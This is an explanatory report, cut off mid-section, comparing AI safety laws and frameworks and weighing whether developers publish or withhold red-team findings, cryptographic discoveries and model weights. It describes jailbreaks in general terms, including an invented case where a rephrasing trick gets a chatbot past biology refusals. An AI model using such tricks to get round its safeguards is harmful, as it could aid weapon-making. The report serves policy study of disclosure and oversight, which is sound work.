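# What AI Developers Should Do When Safety Standards Conflict

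## Who writes AI safety standards, and when two of them truly conflict

AI safety standards are the rules, recommendations and public promises that set out how a company should test, protect and report on an AI model, and how it should decide whether to release it. Legislatures pass laws, standards organisations publish voluntary specifications, companies issue policies for their own models, and researchers give advice. Most of these standards apply at once to a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because it offers the same model in Europe, California and New York.

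The standards mostly agree. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four duties common to all nine: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess what the model could do, and reduce the risks. The nine differ in scope, meaning which companies and models they cover, which harms count, and how large a harm has to be. Much of what people call conflict between AI standards is this kind of difference, which a developer can manage, but some of it is more serious. To tell the two apart, a developer has to know how binding each standard is and exactly what it requires.

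### Laws, and the company policies that laws make binding

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the widest reach. It covers companies that offer AI in the European Union, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of such models. The European Commission says the Act presumes these capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, the regulator can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

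Article 55 of the Act, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists four of these further duties. A provider must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it (trying to make it do harm or fail). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date; older models have until 2 August 2027. Nobody could enforce them for the first year. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order corrections and, in serious cases, request that a provider withdraw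 or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, oversee many of the AI systems that companies build on top of models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, start only in December 2027 and August 2028, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

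The United States has no federal counterpart, so states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year after that. According to METR's summary, all three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's line) and, for most duties, earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents to the state. The laws address catastrophes, meaning more than 50 people dead or injured or more than $1 billion in damage. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states set similar fines. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company followed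 the required procedures, but the auditor need not judge whether the company's models are safe.

These state laws remain binding until a court or Congress acts, but they may not last. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt them, that is, to replace them with a lighter federal law, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, as CSIS recounts.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's own published set of rules for testing its most capable models and for deciding when to build, restrict or release them. Such policies began as promises; twenty companies, for instance, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Now, when a large developer publishes its policy as the framework that California law requires, it can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow it, even though no legislature voted on the policy's rules.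 The developer can also change those rules. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must log how and why they changed their framework, but they can decide what to change as long as they meet the Code's minimum requirements.

### The EU's Code of Practice and harmonised standards

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) dates from July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,400 participants. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. People often misdescribe the Code's legal standing.

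Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations"; the obligations are in the Act. Signing is convenient because the Commission and the board of EU member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow it. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

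Following the Code does not prove that a company is following the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in the first of its specific objectives that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 gives only harmonised standards a presumption of conformity, which is a rebuttable legal assumption that whoever follows a given standard meets the law's matching requirement. In July 2026 the European Union's lawmakers wrote into the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, was therefore mistaken when it wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity". The AI Office could accept that a company kept every commitment in the Code and still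 find that it breached the Act.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, demonstrate its compliance by "alternative adequate means", and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects the company to explain how those measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore still the benchmark for Meta's explanation, even though Meta did not sign it.

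The Code is also a stopgap. Under Article 55, providers may rely on codes of practice until there is a *harmonised standard*, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. adamleonsmith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* stresses that citation is the step that matters, since even a finished European standard has no special legal status without it. Once a standard is cited, a company that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the Act, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. Article 40 of the Act (European Union, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, 2024) grants this presumption for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems. Lawmakers gave the slow arrival of the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

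### Voluntary standards and advice

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Any organisation can adopt the standard and pay an outside auditor for a certificate. Those that don't adopt it face no fine, but they may lose customers who require the certificate. In the EU, a company may offer its use of an ISO/IEC standard as evidence that it complies with the law. However, adamleonsmith notes that such standards carry no presumption of conformity by themselves, so the company has to show how their requirements match the law's.

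The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify companies against the framework or penalise them for not following it.

Researchers' recommendations have no force until somebody adopts them, which happens more often than one might expect. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, proposed in June 2025 that independent experts evaluate frontier models. According to CSIS, lawmakers in California and New York wrote bills that would require third-party review but later removed the requirement, while Illinois kept one only as a procedural audit.

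A better test from a university laboratory can also raise what the Code requires of its signatories without any vote in a parliament, because they must use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluation methods. Signatories must also describe how far their security measures align with international standards or other guidance. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a report by the think tank RAND on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model.

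| Source | Binding force | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall of the model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Law, for the largest developers | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Frontier safety policy | Binding on its author where state law requires it | The same state fines |
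| Harmonised standard | Voluntary; presumption of conformity once cited | Loss of the presumption |
| The Code | Voluntary; recognised means of showing compliance | More questions, and a burden to show other means |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Loss of the certificate |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No penalty |
| Researchers' advice | None until someone adopts it | Criticism |

### Four kinds of conflict

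People say that two standards "conflict" when they mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

- In a direct conflict, no course of action open to the developer satisfies both standards. Suppose one rule requires a developer to prompt its image model for child abuse images, as a safety test, and the local criminal code forbids every such attempt.
- In a difference in strictness, meeting the more demanding standard also meets the other. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit and California does not, so a developer that hires the auditor complies in both states.
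- In a difference in definition, two standards draw the boundaries of a term or a duty in different places, and work for one may not answer the other. The Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess includes harmful manipulation. California's list leaves that out but names theft and extortion by an AI acting autonomously.
- In a conflict of aims, a developer can meet both standards on paper, but serving the purpose of one works against the purpose of the other. Outside testers find more dangers when they have deep access to a model, and each extra person with deep access is another way for the model to leak.

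The middle two are easy to confuse. If one definition sits wholly inside another, the developer can work to the wider one and has only a difference in strictness to deal with. If the two merely overlap, as the lists of risks do, the developer has to cover both. That costs money, but it is possible. (The word "risk" itself has one meaning in ISO's standards and another in the AI Act.)

A conflict of aims is harder to see because the two texts don't contradict each other. For example, according to METR's summary of the Code, evaluators should have adequate access, possibly including a version of the model with minimal safeguards, insofar as this is compatible with the model's security. That wording keeps the duties to allow testing and protect the model consistent, but it leaves the developer to decide how much testing to give up for security, and two honest developers could decide differently.

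### The test for a direct conflict

Two standards conflict directly when no course of action satisfies both. If a developer can comply with both, the conflict is not direct, even if doing so is expensive or irritating.

American courts have asked nearly the same question for decades, in cases about whether federal law displaces state law. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules let Florida's growers pick avocados according to date, size and weight, while California turned away avocados with less than 8 percent oil. The Supreme Court found that growers could comply with both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. Many supposed conflicts between AI standards look similar, because the developer can meet both standards by waiting, doing more or writing two reports.

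Applying the test requires reading the exceptions as closely as the rules and checking when each rule takes effect. A signatory of the Code may replace certain listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. Outside evaluators have a right to publish their findings, but the developer may delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer where disclosure would materially increase the risk. Illinois's audit duty does not start until 2028, so it cannot conflict with another standard in 2026. In the child abuse example, the answer depends on the country, because the European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate such material leaves room for red-teaming where national law recognises a "without right" defence.

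If a developer could resolve a conflict by keeping its product off the market, hardly any direct conflicts would remain, because a company that sells nothing breaks no product rule. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a case about the design and labelling of a drug. AI safety standards differ in that holding a model back is one of the responses they prescribe. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise must restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary. Withholding a model should count as compliance when one of the two standards calls for it, but abandoning a whole country to avoid a conflict should not.

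The test is designed to apply whether or not a standard is binding. A law and a voluntary guideline can be in direct conflict, in which case the developer drops the guideline. The consequences of dropping it are a separate question, and they can be serious if the "voluntary" text is a safety policy that state law has made enforceable.

### Duties to act and duties to refrain

A duty to act requires the developer to do something, such as test a model, report an incident or publish a framework. A duty to refrain forbids something, such as releasing the model or disclosing a weakness. Measure 3.5 of the Code contains both. Signatories generally must give independent evaluators access to their models, and they must not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions.

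Sorting duties this way shows where direct conflicts can arise. Two duties to refrain almost never conflict, because the developer can leave both things undone. Two duties to act mostly compete for staff and money. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, which is inconvenient, but the faster report can serve for both. Two duties to act do conflict if they demand incompatible versions of one thing, such as two different wordings for a single label. The conflict to look for is between a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, as when one rule requires a developer to publish a finding and another requires keeping it secret. If one rule only permits publication and another forbids it, the developer can comply with both by not publishing.

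Two standards that seem to conflict directly may not, because many duties to act apply only under certain conditions. A signatory must give the AI Office a full report on a model before placing it on the market, so that deadline doesn't apply to a model it never places on the market. Other duties apply even if the company never releases the model. For example, large developers in California must normally send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

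### Marginal risk

Some standards judge a model alone, and others judge it against what is already available. The second approach relies on *marginal risk*: the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. Write R(A) for the expected harm in a world where people have the set of tools A. The marginal risk of a new model m is then

R(A ∪ {m}) − R(A).

If an attacker can already get dangerous instructions from a free model, a second model with the same knowledge gives them almost no extra help, even if its answers look alarming.

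The Code applies this reasoning to theft. Samwald and colleagues' chapter exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The chapter doesn't give a reason, but presumably a thief would gain little beyond what a download already offers. Similarly, CSET reads the chapter as requiring signatories to publish summaries of their safety documents only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

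The case for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is that this directs effort to where it can make a difference. Restricting a weak model protects nobody while a stronger one is freely available. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so many small additions can produce a large total risk that nobody approved. If every release adds 1 percent to the existing risk, 70 releases double it. Publishing weights makes this worse because nobody can recall the copies.

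Measure 4.1 of the Code, by contrast, reads more like a test of total risk, because signatories must determine whether each systemic risk from the model, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A model could add very little to what is already available and still fail that test. Two evaluators applying the two different tests could therefore agree on everything the model can do but disagree about whether its developer may release it.

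## Publishing red-team findings or withholding dangerous details

A red team that gets past a model's safeguards has a working prompt, and sometimes a dangerous answer, that an attacker would want. Other researchers need much of the same material to check the finding, and other developers need it to protect their own models. Some standards therefore require a developer to disclose what its testers found, while others allow or advise it to withhold the details.

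A duty to publish red-team findings can conflict with a duty to withhold dangerous details, but the rules mostly avoid this by requiring different levels of disclosure for different recipients. A regulator gets nearly everything, selected researchers get less, and the public gets a summary, so a developer can usually satisfy all the rules at once. The aims of publishing and withholding still conflict, and the developer usually makes the first decision about how much of a bad result is too dangerous to share, even though that result would embarrass it.

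### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The AI Office receives the most detail. Measure 7.3 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory's report to include all results of model evaluations that bear on systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities. The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself.

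Random selection stops a company from picking its five most reassuring examples, but five is a small number. If 3 percent of a model's answers in some test are dangerous, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^5 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. The Office would need roughly 100 samples for a 95 percent chance. Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this. A signatory must also hand over any particular trajectory (the record of what a model did in one test) that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and it must supply a larger random sample if the Office asks for one.

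The company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the Office receives, which makes such a broad demand easier to accept.

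Measure 3.5's ban on retaliation protects outside evaluators who test a model after its release and publish what they find. Among other conditions, they must follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure must state that the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the finding. A longer delay has to be "exceptionally necessary". Samwald and colleagues give a material increase in systemic risk as an example, so a company could argue for other reasons. For comparison, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

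The public receives much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part, but it can leave out every prompt and answer. Measure 10.2 of the Code also requires only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and the company's protections, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

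Neither the law nor the Code does much for other developers, who have an obvious interest in the details because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, borrows from the way software companies handle security flaws. It proposes standard report forms for AI flaws, disclosure programmes at each developer with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass a report to every company the flaw might affect. Measure 3.5 resembles the second proposal, though it protects only evaluators to whom the company has granted access. The Code has no equivalent of the shared centre, so a researcher who reports a flaw to one signatory has no assurance that its competitors will hear of it.

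### The case for withholding

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone to cause it. People also use the term for the information itself. Three of Bostrom's categories are useful for reading a red-team report. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without details because a capable person can learn from it where to look. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public but obscure.

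Deleting the model's answers from a report removes the data hazard, but the idea hazard may remain if the report still mentions which stage of building a weapon the model made easier. Redaction is harder than it sounds because the most informative sentence in a report may contain no technical detail.

Biologists have tried withholding dangerous details, with mixed results. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the methods. The plan depended on a channel through which scientists with a legitimate need could get the methods. Officials meant to set one up but never did. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself,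 unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both journals printed the work in full.

Withholding details worked better in a narrower case. In 2013, researchers in California described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and a medical journal let them leave out the gene sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers had withheld one item and given a reason, and the secrecy would become unnecessary once an effective antitoxin was found. Few redactions in AI safety reports are this limited, come with a stated reason, and have a clear condition for lifting them.

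Another argument for caution is statistical. Suppose ten evaluators all know of a finding that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It supports giving somebody the power to delay publication, but not giving that power to the developer, who is likely to err toward withholding too much.

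Secrecy has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Attackers trade methods, so a withheld jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) may stay secret mainly from the people trying to block it. And if the information is easy to find elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody. The California Legislature accepted that last point when it defined catastrophic risk to exclude the risk from information a model gives out if a source other than an AI model already makes it public in substantially similar form.

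California's law lets a developer redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. Measure 10.2 of the Code allows removals that keep safety and security measures effective or protect sensitive commercial information. A dangerous laboratory protocol fits California's "public safety" ground easily, but it fits the Code's wording less well, since publishing it doesn't weaken any safeguard in the model. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a high-level description wouldn't contain the protocol.

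### What NIST recommends on each side

NIST has gone into more detail than either. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance on preventing people from deliberately using models to cause harm. (The Institute was then part of NIST, and "dual-use" here means useful for both good and dangerous purposes.)

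The Institute recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports with the methods and results of evaluations done before and after release. Developers should also publish a policy on how researchers can report flaws, and a "safe harbor" policy that promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the reporting policy in good faith. They should also pay bounties for flaws, share verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases, and consider letting vetted researchers test versions with fewer safeguards.

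The same recommendations also limit disclosure. Developers should give as much detail about an evaluation as they can "without introducing risks to public safety", and describe their safeguards, but not in enough detail to make them ineffective. They may need to share sensitive details only with national security authorities. A footnote advises developers to weigh the risk of exposing sensitive data against the benefits of transparency when they choose the recipients and the level of detail. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the developer still has to do the weighing.

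The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives more useful advice in its guidance on red-teaming. It advises developers who assess risk to consider that ways around their safeguards may become public, and whether they could fix a flaw quickly if that happened. A model that is safe only while a certain prompt stays unpublished isn't very safe, and a developer that has planned for publication has less reason to fear it.

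None of this is final, as far as public records show. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. The close of that consultation is the last event listed in the Digital Policy Alert database's entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The draft also rested partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked five days after the consultation opened. A developer can take good ideas from the guidance but shouldn't present it as NIST's settled position.

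NIST's more recent work still separates audiences. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices.

| Audience | What it should receive | Main source | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
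| AI Office | All relevant results, random samples, revealing trajectories | Measures 7.3 and 7.7 of the Code | Only what national security laws require |
| Outside evaluators | Access to the model, including a version with few safeguards | Measure 3.5; NIST's draft | Access for evaluators who don't meet the published criteria |
| Other developers | Risk management practices, verified misuse reports | NIST's draft | Sensitive details, at the developer's discretion |
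| The public | Summaries of risks, results and safeguards | SB 53; Measure 10.2 | Details that would endanger safety or security, and commercial secrets |

### Who decides what is too dangerous

The arrangement depends on somebody judging honestly what each audience can safely have. Under Measure 3.5, the company makes that judgment first. It writes the disclosure procedure, receives the finding, and decides whether a delay beyond 30 business days is exceptionally necessary. The Measure doesn't provide for a neutral party to settle disputes. If an evaluator disagrees and publishes on day 31, the company can argue that the evaluator broke the procedure and lost its protection. The AI Office or a court might side with the evaluator, but perhaps only after the company has closed the evaluator's account or sued.

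Evaluators also have a less obvious reason to give way. The company selects them under criteria it writes itself, so an evaluator that hopes to test the next model will hesitate to force a dispute over this one. If the company doesn't select that evaluator again, it is hard to prove that the decision was retaliation.

A well-meaning company may still misjudge which findings are dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that experts may closely guard information about some risks, such as biological and chemical weapons, and that developers may lack access to the expertise they need to assess them. The company could suppress harmless results because they look frightening, or publish a dangerous hint because nobody on its staff recognised the danger.

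Several rules make it harder for a company to withhold embarrassing findings by calling them dangerous. A company that hides a poor score from the public under Measure 10.2 still has to show it to the regulator, the AI Office. California law requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for removal permits, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer also can't use a contract to stop employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks from telling the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger.

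These protections leave developers room to hide information. California lets them redact trade secrets even when publishing them would pose no danger. Its redaction rule requires developers to keep the original but doesn't require them to send it to anyone. The Code doesn't require signatories to mark what they have removed from a public summary, so readers may not know that something is missing, whereas readers of a California disclosure can see that it is.

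Findings that outside evaluators make after release are another weak spot. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A company that has convinced itself a finding is minor may see no such grounds, and the Office might not hear of it until the next routine update, which normally comes every six months for the company's most capable models. Measure 3.5 doesn't forbid an evaluator from telling the Office sooner, and an evaluator who suspects a cover-up would be wise to do so.

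Developers can roughly separate dangerous details from embarrassing ones by asking what each line would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. A working prompt clearly gives attackers a new ability, while a failure rate mostly doesn't. It may help them choose which model to try first, but they could learn that in an afternoon. A company that publishes its prompts but withholds its failure rates is withholding the wrong information. Hiding which model produced which results is a milder version of the same choice. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, named the four chatbots that had helped them plan attacks but reported the individual results only under the letters A to D.

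### Two cryptography discoveries, one published and one withheld

Two decisions in late 2026 show how developers choose between publishing and withholding when the stakes are high. Both concern cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. The models found weaknesses in other people's systems rather than in their own safeguards, but the choice is much the same.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading candidate for protecting data against future quantum computers. Two NIST standards are based on it: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. One of the papers describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use.

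Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 16 November, before publishing them, according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group issued its assessment on the day the papers came out, so readers got the attack and an outside opinion of it together.

That opinion explains why publication was defensible. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For lattices built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, the time is about

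n^O(log n).

This is a serious theoretical result because making the components larger adds much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. But the NIST standards instead keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which steeply increases the number of operations the attack needs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. No such computation is possible, and the attack would need a large quantum computer in any case.

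Publication therefore helped defenders considerably without giving attackers anything they could use. The group recommended that organisations use the highest security level each application can support and combine systems based on different mathematics, and it urged NIST to standardise alternatives sooner. The papers also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a more conservative design. Defenders could not have weighed any of this if Anthropic had announced only that it had found "a weakness".

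Publication carried risk. The group expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, and some of those who try may be hostile. An improved attack could matter a great deal, because ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), an article for the security news site The Record. Anthropic had made a similar choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). That paper described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and noted that neither affected any system in use.

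On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

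They did publish the remedy. The companies support the government's call to move faster to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The remedy is the useful part for much of the public, since an organisation can replace its old cryptography without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Separating the remedy from the flaw is a good technique that AI developers could also use for ordinary red-team findings.

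The statement is less useful to an organisation that can't replace everything at once. It doesn't help a hospital with hundreds of old devices choose which algorithm to remove first.

Partial disclosure also left outsiders to speculate. Martin reported that rumours had circulated for two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, a common encryption method. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether the US government's warning on 2 December referred to those papers or to something else. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency, said the new discovery was valid and separate from the papers, but would not identify the algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of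 conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A single announcement on 2 December, with the content of the joint statement issued three days later, would probably have prevented some of this without weakening security.

The difference between the two decisions seems right. The published attack couldn't harm anyone yet and gave defenders years to prepare, while an attack on cryptography in use might help an adversary before defenders had moved. But the decision to withhold assumes that nobody else will find the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that AI is advancing quickly and that other countries have laboratories too. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems, and Martin reported that the country's cyber agency had not changed it. If somebody else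 makes the discovery in 2028, organisations that followed the timetable may still be unprotected despite the warning.

The case also shows that sorting information by audience is difficult because "the regulator" may be several governments that don't tell each other everything. The companies reported to the United States, and Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Both companies have signed the Code, so if they offer these models in the EU, they will have to give the AI Office the relevant evaluation results. The Code allows redactions that national security laws require, but a government's informal advice to keep quiet is not such a law.

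### One finding, sorted by audience

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a chatbot after its release, under Measure 3.5. The evaluator asks it 200 biology questions that it should refuse. One way of rephrasing the questions gets past the refusals 34 times. Most of the answers are wrong or could come from a textbook, but biologists who grade them find that six would help someone get past a laboratory problem that usually stops amateurs. The company builds a filter against the rephrasing, and on a second test the chatbot refuses all but one question.

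The details are invented. The table divides the material in a way that would respect the Code, California's law and NIST's draft, though none of them specifies a division this detailed.

| Item | AI Office | Evaluators and other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate: 34 of 200, six of them serious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the evaluator designed and graded the test | In full | In full | In outline |
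| The 200 questions | In full | Only those who will repeat the test | Subject area only |
| The rephrasing trick | In full, at once | Developers at once, so that they can check their own models | Once the filter works, normally within 30 business days |
| The six serious answers | In full, through a secure channel | Only the biologists who grade them | Never |
| Which laboratory problem the answers solved | In full | Specialists who can guard against it | No |
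| The filter and its second test | In full, with known limits | Results, and enough detail to copy the filter | Results |
| The reasons for keeping the chatbot on the market | In full | Summary | Summary |

The failure rate is the finding the company would most like to hide and has the weakest case for hiding. If the company withholds it for public safety, it should have to explain how publishing the number would help anyone build a weapon.

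The six answers should be treated the opposite way. They materially inform the understanding of the risk, so they belong in the company's updated report to the AI Office, even though a random sample of five would probably miss all of them. Each additional copy could be stolen, so the evaluator and the company have reason to limit who holds the answers. If the evaluator published them, it could also lose its protection under Measure 3.5, which doesn't cover evaluators who intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.

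Other developers need to know about the rephrasing trick immediately, because their models may have the same flaw, but the public can wait until the filter works. If the filter keeps failing, the company may ask for more than 30 business days. It should give the AI Office a reason and a new date, because a delay with no end date is hard to distinguish from suppression.

People will disagree most about whether to name the laboratory problem. The name reveals no method, and independent scientists could use it to judge whether the evaluator was right to be alarmed. But it would also show a would-be attacker which part of the work a chatbot can now do. The table lists the name as withheld from the public, on the view that a few specialists can check the evaluator's judgement on everyone's behalf, which works only if the company doesn't choose all of them.

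## Releasing model weights or protecting them

A company can't reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, because nobody can collect the copies, whereas a company that withholds a dangerous prompt can still publish it later. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic nevertheless favour open weights, for good reasons. But the Code and several companies' own safety policies treat the theft of the same files as a serious danger and call for expensive protection against it.

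These standards have conflicting aims, but their requirements don't conflict directly. None of them requires a developer to publish a model's weights, and the Code's duty to protect the weights ends once they are public. A developer can therefore protect the weights from theft for a year and then release them to everyone, including the people who would have stolen them.

### The case for publishing

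A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, adapt it to its work and keep patients' records in the building. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists these benefits and adds that no provider can alter or discontinue a downloaded model that users depend on.

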